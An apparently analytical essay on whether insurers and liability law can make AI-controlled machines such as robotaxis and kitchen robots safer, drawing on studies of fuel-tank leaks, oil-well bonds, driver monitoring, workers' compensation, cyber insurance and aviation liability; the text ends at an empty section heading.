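Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the motor insurer must first compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so it wouldn't apply to a Tesla that needs supervision.

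In a Texas lawsuit that Axios describes, a cyclist is suing Avride over a 2024 collision with one of its delivery robots in Austin. The cyclist alleges that the robot failed to yield, and Avride blames the cyclist. Under the British act, the victim in such a dispute would not have to find out what the software did, which the insurer is much better able to do. The two sides could still argue over fault, because the insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame.

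Whether the insurer investigates depends on the size of the claim. If the insurer has paid a pedestrian £40,000, and proving a software defect would cost £60,000, it will probably accept the loss. If the same defect has caused ten such accidents, it can spend £60,000 once and pursue the manufacturer for £400,000. A large insurer with many customers in the same model of car is therefore the most likely to discover a shared fault, though it still needs the manufacturer's data to prove the fault.

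The rule has mixed effects on incentives to prevent accidents. The motor insurer must now pay for accidents whose victims could never have proved a defect, so it has more reason to prefer safe cars and charge less to insure them. If it expects to recover its full costs, though, it has little reason to do so, and the incentive to improve safety shifts to the manufacturer and its product liability insurer. The act also gives owners a direct reason to install safety-critical updates, because the motor insurer can limit what it pays its own customer if the customer knowingly failed to install one or altered the software.

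### Fewer injuries, larger verdicts

A leading underwriter warns in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that lower injury rates may not reduce insurers' losses on robotaxis in US courts. A "nuclear" verdict is an exceptionally large award, usually over $10 million. When a human driver causes a terrible crash, the insurer seldom pays more than the policy limit, and most drivers have few assets to cover the rest. A technology company can pay far more, and a jury may be angrier with it.

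If the average injury claim costs $30,000, then at the rates in the second Swiss Re study, injury claims would cost about $31,000 per million miles for human drivers and $2,400 for Waymo. One $50 million verdict against Waymo every two billion miles would add $25,000 per million miles, wiping out most of the $28,600 saving. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, which is too few to tell whether such verdicts will come more or less often than that.

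Insurers are probably thinking of *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the harm at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said that the driver was solely at fault and that it would appeal.

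Most of the $243 million was punitive damages, which an insurer would not necessarily have paid, because Florida generally doesn't let companies insure against them for their own misconduct. This gap in cover may improve safety, since the company can't pass the punishment on to an insurer. The case is a better guide to Lemonade's risks than to Waymo's, because the jury placed two-thirds of the blame on a human who was supposed to be watching the road, and a driverless taxi has no such person. If an appeals court overturned the verdict, insurers might worry less about the size of awards, but they would still not know how a jury would treat a car with nobody at the wheel.

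Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned closed freeway construction zones. Nobody had reported an injury, so an insurer looking only at injuries would have seen no sign of the problem before the recall. The IIHS study and Waymo's human benchmarks both exclude freeways, so their figures couldn't have revealed it either.

Regulators have acted more visibly than insurers on freeway driving. In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides after California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed new restrictions, according to *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Carlson and Lung, 2026). An insurer could have achieved a similar result by refusing to cover freeway driving or charging more for it, but it would have needed reports of near misses as well as claims. It might also have lost Waymo to a less demanding competitor, a risk the California regulator doesn't face.

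### What kitchens and warehouses lack

| Driverless taxis | Robots in kitchens and warehouses |
|---|---|
| Many states set a high minimum for liability cover | Most states require workers' compensation, but usually no law makes a restaurant insure against injuring diners |
| Insurers can compare people and machines per mile | Machines count baskets, boxes or hours, and companies rarely publish the totals |
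| Companies must report most crashes, including those that injure bystanders | Employers report only severe injuries to workers |
| Waymo designs the driving system, runs the fleet and pays for the harm | The manufacturer, the integrator and the deployer are often separate businesses |
| One fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles | Miso had 14 Flippy units in restaurants at the end of 2025 |

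Warehouses are more like robotaxis than kitchens are. Amazon designs many of its own warehouse robots and has more than a million of them, so it could compare injuries per robot-hour across software versions, much as Waymo compares crashes per mile. But Amazon may cover its own losses, and then no outside insurer would see the comparison.

The most serious disadvantage for kitchen robots may be the lack of a human baseline. Swiss Re could look up how often human drivers in the same zip codes damaged someone's property, but nobody seems to have published how many burns human cooks suffer per million baskets. Even if Miso published a perfect injury record, an insurer couldn't tell how much safer the robot was than a person.

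## Which industries became safer because insurers demanded it?

Counting how many burns human cooks suffer per million baskets would help an insurer set a price, but it wouldn't show whether the price prevents burns. To find that out, researchers have to compare similar businesses that faced different demands from their insurers. Nobody seems to have done this for restaurant fire suppression, but economists have done it for fuel tanks, oil wells and car drivers.

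### Michigan's leaking fuel tanks

Gas stations once stored fuel in underground tanks of bare steel, which rust and eventually leak into the groundwater. Federal rules from 1988 require tank owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup, normally by having at least $1 million of coverage. Private insurance was expensive, so many states created funds that covered the owners instead. A typical fund charged about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax paid for the rest.

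By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks in Michigan with leaks in Illinois and Indiana, which both kept their funds, using data on about 236,000 tanks over 14 years.

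Private insurers priced the tanks by risk. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and it raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. In 1997, for a typical set of three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer offered no cover and two others charged $3,800 and $5,610 a year. Prices like these could give owners a reason to replace old tanks early. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, while paying for the new tanks a year sooner cost the owner about $2,700.

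| State | Cover after June 1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat price | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat price | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks from rust or close them. But the annual rate fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 sites. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, the saving comes to $400 million.

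The estimate of 3,200 fewer leaks may overstate the insurers' effect. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal deadline had more leaks to prevent there. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 2.56. The difference of 0.94 amounts to about 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years, which is still a large effect.

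Changes in the tanks make the insurance explanation more convincing. Among stations that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks over 20 years old didn't change in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. Stations that stayed open account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and stations that closed account for the rest. Similar shares of stations closed in all three states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more often.

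Michigan's owners also had a new reason to hide leaks, because a private insurer, unlike a state fund, would charge them more after one. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, buyers normally tested a site before paying for it, and an insurer could cancel the cover of an owner who lied. But the researchers had no hard data on unreported leaks. They also wanted the study repeated in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

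The study compares two kinds of insurance, not insured stations with uninsured ones. Michigan's station owners were at first like the firm in the earlier example that saves nothing by installing a burner sensor, and later like the one that saves up to $10,000. The result therefore shows that good pricing can undo the carelessness that badly priced insurance encourages, which Abraham and Schwarcz would readily accept. It doesn't directly show that insurance improves safety more than liability alone, though insurance probably does for small stations, because cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than the station will ever earn.

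Governments have other ways to prevent leaks, but these can fail for the same small firms. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak don't deter a firm that can escape them through bankruptcy, and that firms ignore orders to manage their risks. Private insurers find it easier than state funds to refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules. State funds could in theory have refused too, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that the funds didn't necessarily do so, because owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement.

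### Texas oil producers who needed a bond

An oil producer that goes bankrupt can leave its wells for the state to plug. A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to have a bond or similar guarantee. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay for the cleanup if the producer doesn't. Insurers based the price on whether a producer could afford environmental costs and how safely it had operated, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

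Each producer had to meet the bond requirement when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't pick a later one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to separate the effect of the bond from changes in the oil price and everything else that affected all producers at once.

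About 16% of producers left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, compared with about 11% that would have left otherwise. The increase came from small producers. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, up from 17% the year before, while the exit rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Departing firms together abandoned about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the small firms' lost production.

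Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* considers whether other rule changes or an industry-wide improvement could explain the jump in exits and the fall in abandoned wells in Texas. It lists all the rule changes from 2001 and 2002, most of which were procedural, such as letting firms file for drilling permits electronically. It also finds no similar jump in exits or fall in abandoned wells in neighbouring Louisiana, as would be expected if the whole industry had improved.

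The evidence on blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, is weaker. They fell by 69% in Texas but by 51% relative to Louisiana, and the published standard error puts the relative fall anywhere from about 5% to 97%. Boomhower dates the fall in violations from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before the requirement took effect. Producers may have cleaned up early to qualify for a cheaper bond, but no insurer had made them do so yet.

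The improvement came partly from a change in which companies produced oil and partly from producers becoming more careful. A similar requirement for makers of kitchen robots might therefore work partly by pushing out the financially weakest companies, some of which might be safe. A bond's price depends on a company's finances as well as its safety, so a careful start-up with little money could pay more than a careless manufacturer with a lot.

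Even with the bond requirement, Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, the Texas Tribune (2025) reports. One reason may be that bonds are too small. An analysis by ProPublica and Capital & Main, published by High Country News, found that the money set aside for cleanup covers less than 2% of the projected cost across the 15 states that produce nearly all US oil and gas.

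Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. The same could happen with robots. A restaurant chain that replaces its fryers after five years might sell the old ones to small restaurants that have no maintenance contract and little to lose from a fire.

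### Drivers who agreed to be watched

A large US car insurer offered new customers a small device that recorded their mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking for up to six months. Customers who agreed got about 5% off immediately. Their discount on later premiums depended on how they drove and averaged about 7%. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million of the insurer's customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

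Safer drivers are more likely to accept such an offer, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the device's effect. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and adjusted for any change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Drivers had 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car, which implies about 30% fewer over a fully monitored six months. The study focuses on liability claims, which drivers can't easily hide from the insurer because other people bring them.

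The improvement didn't last, since Jin and Vasserman measured it by how much claims rose after the device was removed. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed monitoring. If 15% of customers have 30% fewer claims, total claims fall by about 4.5%, and only for six months.

The insurer had no claims data from before the customers joined, so Jin and Vasserman could only check that the two groups' claims moved in parallel after monitoring ended. Drivers who volunteered may have found it easier to change their driving than others would. And because the insurer rewarded low mileage, some of them may have just driven less, which would still prevent crashes but wouldn't mean they drove better.

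Insurers could also use the recordings to set prices. The best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers had 60% fewer claims in the next six months than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. An average customer has a liability claim about once in ten years, so an insurer that waits for claims would need much longer to tell these drivers apart. Nine of the ten largest US insurers now offer some form of monitoring, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*.

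Being recorded by an insurer won't make a robot's learned model lower a basket more gently, but it might change how the people around the robot behave. Staff may cut the power before clearing a jam if they know the log shows whether they did, and a manufacturer may test an update for longer if its premium depends on the number of emergency stops afterwards. The drivers' relapse suggests that the recording should be permanent. This is easier with a robot, which already has the sensors and doesn't need privacy, although the cook working next to it does.

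### Workers' compensation: fewer injuries or fewer claims?

Workers' compensation is where experience rating matters most. An insurer starts with a standard premium for the employer's industry and payroll, then adjusts it for the employer's own claims. In simplified form:

premium = standard premium × (Z × own losses ÷ expected losses + 1 − Z)

Z is the weight the insurer gives to the employer's own record, like the weight actuaries gave to each city's taxi crashes. It is close to 0 for a small employer, whose record is mostly luck, and can reach 1 for a very large one. Suppose a restaurant has a standard premium of $6,000 and a Z of 0.1, while a national chain has a standard premium of $1.2 million and a Z of 0.9. If both have twice their expected losses, the restaurant's premium rises by 10% to $6,600 and the chain's rises by 90% to $2.28 million, so the chain has far more reason to prevent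 injuries.

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Higher benefits could make workplaces more dangerous, because workers who lose less from an injury may take less care, or safer, because employers pay more. Using national survey data from 1982 and then-new government figures on deaths at work, they found that the effect on employers outweighed any effect on workers' care.

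Deaths are a good measure because they are harder for an employer to hide than minor injuries such as a sprained wrist. However, the design is much weaker than the fuel-tank study's. The survey data come from a single year, and no state had abolished workers' compensation, so the 20% figure uses differences in benefits to extrapolate to having no benefits at all. Employers also have other reasons to prevent injuries. Ruser and Butler list the higher wages that dangerous jobs command, government fines, and the cost of disrupted work and lost skills. These other incentives may also differ in states with generous benefits.

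In 2007, Emile Tompa and colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto reviewed the research and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. They found stronger evidence that government penalties do. An employer that breaks a machine-guarding rule may pay a fine within months, while its premium rises only if somebody gets hurt, and then over several years.

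Most of these studies count claims, and employers can reduce claims without preventing injuries. If a $20,000 burn adds about $18,000 to the chain's later premiums, the chain saves that $18,000 whether it prevents the burn or persuades the cook not to report it. A manager might pay for the treatment privately, offer a bonus to a team that reports no injuries, or contest every claim until people stop filing them. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that experience rating led them to invest more in safety and also to manage claims more aggressively.

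Claim suppression could explain part of the 51% fall in Ohio's robot-related claims described earlier. Suppression would be a serious problem for an insurer that priced kitchen robots by their injury claims, because most burns are small and easy to leave out of the records. As with near misses, the insurer could compare reported injuries with the robot's log of emergency stops.

### Boilers, mills and crash tests

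Older stories about insurers and safety are more famous than any of these studies, but they are weaker evidence. CSIS says insurance has been the "load-bearing regulator" of risky American industries for more than a century. Its examples show that insurers helped write safety standards, but not how many accidents the insurers prevented, because other things changed at the same time.

| Industry | What insurers did | What else could explain the improvement |
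|---|---|---|
| New England mills, from 1835 | Mutuals inspected their members' mills and later pressed them to install sprinklers | The mutuals chose well-run mills, and sprinklers got better |
| Steam boilers, from 1866 | Hartford Steam Boiler sold insurance together with regular inspections | Steel replaced iron, and states passed boiler laws |
| Electrical equipment, from 1894 | Insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, to test products | Cities adopted electrical codes, and wiring improved |
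| Cars, from 1959 | Insurers funded IIHS, which later published crash-test ratings | Federal safety standards and the government's own crash ratings |

Textile mills are the best example of an insurer rewarding care. Zachariah Allen, who owned a mill in Rhode Island, had spent money on fire protection, but his insurer wouldn't lower his premium because it charged all mills the same rate. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded a mutual insurer that accepted only well-protected mills. That company and others like it eventually became FM, whose sprinkler standards now apply to automated warehouses.

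Losses at these mutuals were low, but they would have been low even if inspections had made no mill safer, because the mutuals admitted only careful mills. If a careful mill has a serious fire once in 200 years and a careless one once in 50, a mutual that admits only careful mills will have a quarter as many serious fires per mill as an insurer of careless ones. Inspections may have reduced fires much further, particularly once they led members to install sprinklers, but we can't separate the two effects from the mutuals' accounts.

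Hartford Steam Boiler was founded a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,000 people. It spent heavily on inspectors, who could find corrosion or a stuck safety valve before a boiler burst. Owners who wanted insurance had to let the inspector in and make the repairs. This very plausibly made boilers safer, although careful owners were probably also more likely to want an inspection. Regulation came later. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules, and mechanical engineers published a national code a decade later. Hartford's experience probably helped with both, so some of the safety improvement attributed to law may be due to the insurer.

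Fire insurers had a similar influence on building rules. CSIS reports that they founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that insurers still grade how strictly each community enforces its building codes and base their prices on the grade. Lax inspections can therefore raise residents' premiums. In such cases the insurers' standard became the law, so it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

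The evidence for the crash tests is stronger. IIHS has found that drivers of cars rated highest in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated lowest. So the test measures something that matters, and manufacturers have repeatedly redesigned cars that did badly. But they did this mainly because buyers read the ratings. Insurers rarely refuse to cover a car with a poor rating. For AI-controlled machines, this suggests that insurers could improve safety by paying for a shared test and publishing the results, even if no policy required a pass, because customers such as restaurant chains would read the ratings before renting a fryer.

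Trout observes that both sides of the debate over regulation by insurance have mostly collected examples, and admits to having done the same. Histories like these show how an insurer might reduce accidents, but not how often insurers succeed, because a company that inspected boilers for decades without preventing any accidents would not have become famous.

### What anaesthetists learned from old claims

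Anaesthesia is a better model for incident records. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors covered by the malpractice insurer that the Harvard hospitals jointly owned, but they accounted for about 12% of its payments. Senior anaesthetists reviewed its claims and found that the worst injuries often happened because nobody had noticed that a patient was no longer getting enough oxygen.

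In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, monitor breathing and circulation continuously, and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards a year later. It also began to collect closed claims from insurers across the country, so that reviewers could look for patterns too rare to notice at any one hospital. Breathing problems accounted for the largest group of claims, and the reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of them.

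The results at Harvard were encouraging but not conclusive. John Eichhorn, one of the anaesthetists who wrote the standards, counted ten serious accidents among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three accidents, and chance alone would produce one or none about 17% of the time. New equipment also arrived in those years, including the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen. A later Danish trial randomly assigned about 20,000 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Staff with an oximeter noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have clearly fewer complications overall.

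Still, anaesthetists could learn from the claims which failures to investigate, even without an accident rate. With enough detailed files, a reviewer can notice a recurring failure without knowing how many operations went well. Robot insurers are in a similar position, because they don't know how many robots are in use or for how many hours. Fifty detailed claims might show that most spills happened after steam fogged the camera, and every manufacturer could act on that.

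### Which of these conditions do robots meet?

In the clearest successes, insurers could easily check for the precaution they wanted. A tank's age and number of walls are on the receipt, and a sprinkler is in plain view. Many precautions around an AI-controlled machine are just as easy to check, including splash guards, burner cut-offs, and whether the manufacturer sends an update to a few machines first, but the quality of the learned model is harder to judge. Insurers knew that old steel tanks leak, but they know nothing comparable about models that would let them tell from a description alone that one is ten times as risky as another. The software version is easy to record, and it could become as useful as a tank's age once insurers have enough claims for each version.

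Fuel tanks also leaked often enough for insurers to learn quickly which ones to charge more for. Michigan had well over a thousand leaks a year before the change. Suppose an insurer wants to confirm that a second sensor cuts the yearly chance of a serious fryer accident from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need about 2,300 fryer-years of data with the sensor and 2,300 without. Collecting that much data from Miso's 14 fryers would take more than 300 years. Driverless taxis and large warehouse fleets already have enough crashes or injuries for this kind of comparison, but insurers can make it only if the companies share their data.

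Inspection can be cheap for robots in a chain of identical kitchens, and logs can replace many visits. Small restaurants are harder to inspect because each has its own layout. The law also required tank owners, oil producers, employers and drivers to have insurance or some other guarantee, so they couldn't avoid a demanding insurer by going without either. A restaurant can usually go without insurance for its robots, unless its landlord or lender objects.

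Insurers could pool what they know, as the mill mutuals and the anaesthetists did, but nobody seems to collect robot claims from different insurers in one place. Each insurer with three or four claims keeps them in its own files, where they are of little use. Manufacturers may also prefer to settle quietly, and later reviews can't use the robot's data if the settlement keeps it secret.

None of the earlier industries had to deal with remote updates. When one tank in Michigan rusted through, the tank at the next station was no more likely to leak, so insurers could price coverage for each tank by its age and material. An insurer can learn very little about a fryer's next update from the fryer's age or record.

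## Where did insurance or liability fail to improve safety?

Cyber insurers have covered software that changes and is widely shared for more than twenty years. Their policies pay for data breaches and for attacks such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand this market, because many people in government and business believed a larger market would make computer systems safer.

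In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for attacks and avoid liability for them, but does little to prevent them. They expect the same of AI insurance. Supporters of cyber insurance had expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, while a government might need years to pass one regulation.

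### Questionnaires instead of tests

Most cyber insurers judge a new customer by a long questionnaire, which might ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A company can honestly answer yes even if it forgot to turn this on for a few old accounts, and an attacker could get in through any one of them.

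Testing the network would be more reliable, but it is expensive. Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year for cyber insurance and a thorough test costs $30,000. An insurer that pays for the test will probably lose money on the policy, and one that makes the customer pay may lose the customer to a rival that only sends a form. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers have pressed insurers to keep their checks light.

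Since insurers can't easily tell which customers are well protected, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spends $100,000 on better security may save nothing on its premium, just as a restaurant with a flat premium saves nothing by installing a burner sensor.

Cyber insurers could still have learned from their claims, as the anaesthetists did. But after an attack they often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation, who may not want a written record of missing safeguards that victims could use in court. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This keeps the company from learning what to fix and the insurer from learning what to require of its other customers.

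Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, which insurers hadn't expected. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even complete records of past attacks might not have warned them, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. Insurers also worry that a single flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every country and industry at once. Many have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding attacks by foreign governments.

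Cyber insurance still became a large and profitable business. Insurers can make money by basing prices on a customer's revenue and industry, which predict claims well enough, but this doesn't reward customers for being careful. Robot insurers could end up in the same position if they based prices on machine type and restaurant size. Their profits would then be little evidence of whether kitchens had become safer.

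### Did stricter requirements help?

Cyber insurers have become more demanding since the ransomware losses. Trout reports that they now widely require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously, often with help from the cloud companies that host them. Scanning helps with the questionnaire problem because insurers no longer have to rely entirely on customers' answers.

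It is much less clear how many attacks this has prevented. Trout gives no figure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, but software companies and regulators were promoting it too, and a safeguard can become common without attacks becoming rarer. A convincing study could compare similar companies whose policies came up for renewal just before and just after their insurer introduced the requirement. Boomhower made a similar comparison using the renewal dates of Texas oil producers' licences.

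Trout accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but thinks a better-designed market could produce a different result. For example, laws that force companies to disclose breaches give insurers and their customers less reason to hide evidence and more reason to prevent attacks. A mutual insurer that covers a whole industry doesn't have to compete for customers by asking fewer questions. Even a crude premium discourages some risky activity, as Shavell argued.

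Trout also rejects the idea that insurers need a long claims record before they can price a risk. By the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear power stations estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years. Trout considers this roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers had a strong reason to study the reactors closely because they knew they were covering a possible catastrophe. This is a useful precedent for insuring against a bad update to a large robot fleet, but less so for insuring small restaurants, because a nuclear station is worth an engineer's visit and the government inspects it anyway.

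### Would robot insurers have the same problems?

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may be able to model self-driving car crashes reliably, because crashes are hard to hide. They are pessimistic mainly about software that gives bad advice, moves money by mistake or helps someone write malicious code, where outsiders may never learn that AI was involved.

| Problem in cyber insurance | Does it apply to AI-controlled machines? |
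|---|---|
| Companies kept attacks secret | Partly: a fire is hard to hide, but a small burn isn't |
| Attackers adapted to new defences | Less: hot oil doesn't adapt, though hackers could attack a connected robot |
| Insurers relied on customers' answers | Less: an inspector can press the emergency stop and watch the arm |
| Insurers didn't know which safeguards worked | Partly: engineers understand splash guards much better than tests of learned models |
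| Lawyers limited what investigators wrote down | Yes, unless a law or contract gives the insurer the robot's logs |
| One flaw could affect many customers | Yes, if the machines share software |

An insurer can know that a fryer burned someone without knowing why, and it needs to know the cause before it can require the right precaution. CSIS describes this problem for AI generally, saying that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a good system for checking such claims.

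Robot insurers may find it harder than cyber insurers to build up expertise. Most cyber losses now fall under a separate cyber policy, so the insurers that sell it can build up expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that AI losses are spread across many kinds of insurance. Each of the insurers that split the cost of the fryer fire might see only one such claim in years.

But robot insurers can also draw on existing testing laboratories, fire codes and kitchen inspectors. An insurer could therefore handle the hardware well and still repeat the cyber insurers' mistakes with the software.

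### Did car insurance cause more deaths?

Cyber insurers are accused of doing too little good, but car insurance may have done some harm. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) looked for moral hazard in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Many states began to require car insurance during those years, 22 of them by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

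Cohen and Dehejia used the new laws as an "instrumental variable", meaning something that changes how many people are insured but shouldn't affect deaths in any other way. Simply comparing deaths in states with many and few insured drivers would be misleading, because dangerous roads may themselves persuade people to buy insurance. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each one-point drop was associated with about 2% more deaths. Together, these figures imply that the increase in insured drivers caused by the laws raised road deaths by about 5%.

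In its simplest form, the method behind this estimate divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on the number of uninsured drivers. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, the result was unclear, which weakens the estimate. The effect was slightly negative in one version and positive in another, and neither result was statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm. The two calculations may also differ because figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. Either way, the study is better evidence that some newly insured drivers became less careful than that compulsory insurance made roads more dangerous overall.

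Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. By 1975, 16 states had them. Compared with compulsory insurance alone, no-fault laws were associated with about 6% more deaths, and the effect was larger in states that made it harder to sue. That estimate implies 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if every state had such a law. But the increase was smaller and not statistically significant in the four years around each law's introduction, and earlier researchers disagreed about whether there was any increase. Elisabeth Landes, for example, found an increase in 1982, but two researchers who repeated her analysis with more years of data found the opposite.

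*On the Road Again* followed US states from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where states required drivers to carry more insurance. This is a problem for the argument that a higher minimum gives insurers more reason to check their customers. Higher minimums should help only if insurers do the checking, and for most of that period car insurers could see crashes, tickets and the type of car but had no practical way to watch how their customers drove. The results fit Shavell's warning that compulsory insurance can make people less careful when the insurer can't observe their care.

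Compulsory insurance still helps the people whom these drivers injure, and Cohen and Dehejia stress that they measured only one side of the balance.

No-fault rules don't always weaken the incentive to take care. No-fault car laws reduced what careless drivers owed to others, but workers' compensation, which is also no-fault, makes employers pay for injuries in workplaces they control. Trout credits workers' compensation with getting insurers' engineers into factories, and notes that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery must account for some of that decline.

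### Pilots who could no longer sue

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had badly hurt American makers of small aircraft. Planes last for decades, and a manufacturer could face a claim over one it had built in the 1930s. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. The act immediately applied to well over half of the small planes in the country, so their pilots and owners could no longer recover money from the manufacturer if they were injured.

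Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change to study how pilots behave when they can't sue. This effect is usually hard to isolate because a change in liability affects manufacturers as well as users. But the manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could no longer change their safety, so any sudden change in accidents would have to come mainly from the people who flew and maintained them.

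Tabarrok estimates in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%. An average plane had roughly a 0.7% chance of an accident each year, so this means about one fewer accident per 1,000 planes each year.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft gives a slightly smaller drop, of about 11%. They compared older and younger planes in a sample of 20,000 from the national aircraft register, before and after the law, allowing for the ordinary effects of age. They found almost the same drop when they looked only at planes that reached 18 after 1994. When they tested 1987 as a false date for the law, the drop disappeared, as it should. A simpler comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a drop of about 15%, but there were too few data to rule out chance.

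Part of the improvement came from flying less. Owners retired more of their old planes, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. To test whether pilots also took more care, Helland and Tabarrok had to use accident reports, the only records of seat belt use and plane inspections. Pilots who crash aren't typical, so the study focused on crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. After the law, pilots in these crashes were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had their planes inspected recently.

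The right to sue may seem unlikely to influence people who were already risking their lives. The draft found a drop only in minor accidents, where money might plausibly matter more. According to Tabarrok, the published version also found fewer major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure. The overall drop looks fairly solid, but the change between versions makes it less clear which accidents the law prevented.

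### What the aircraft study means for a restaurant

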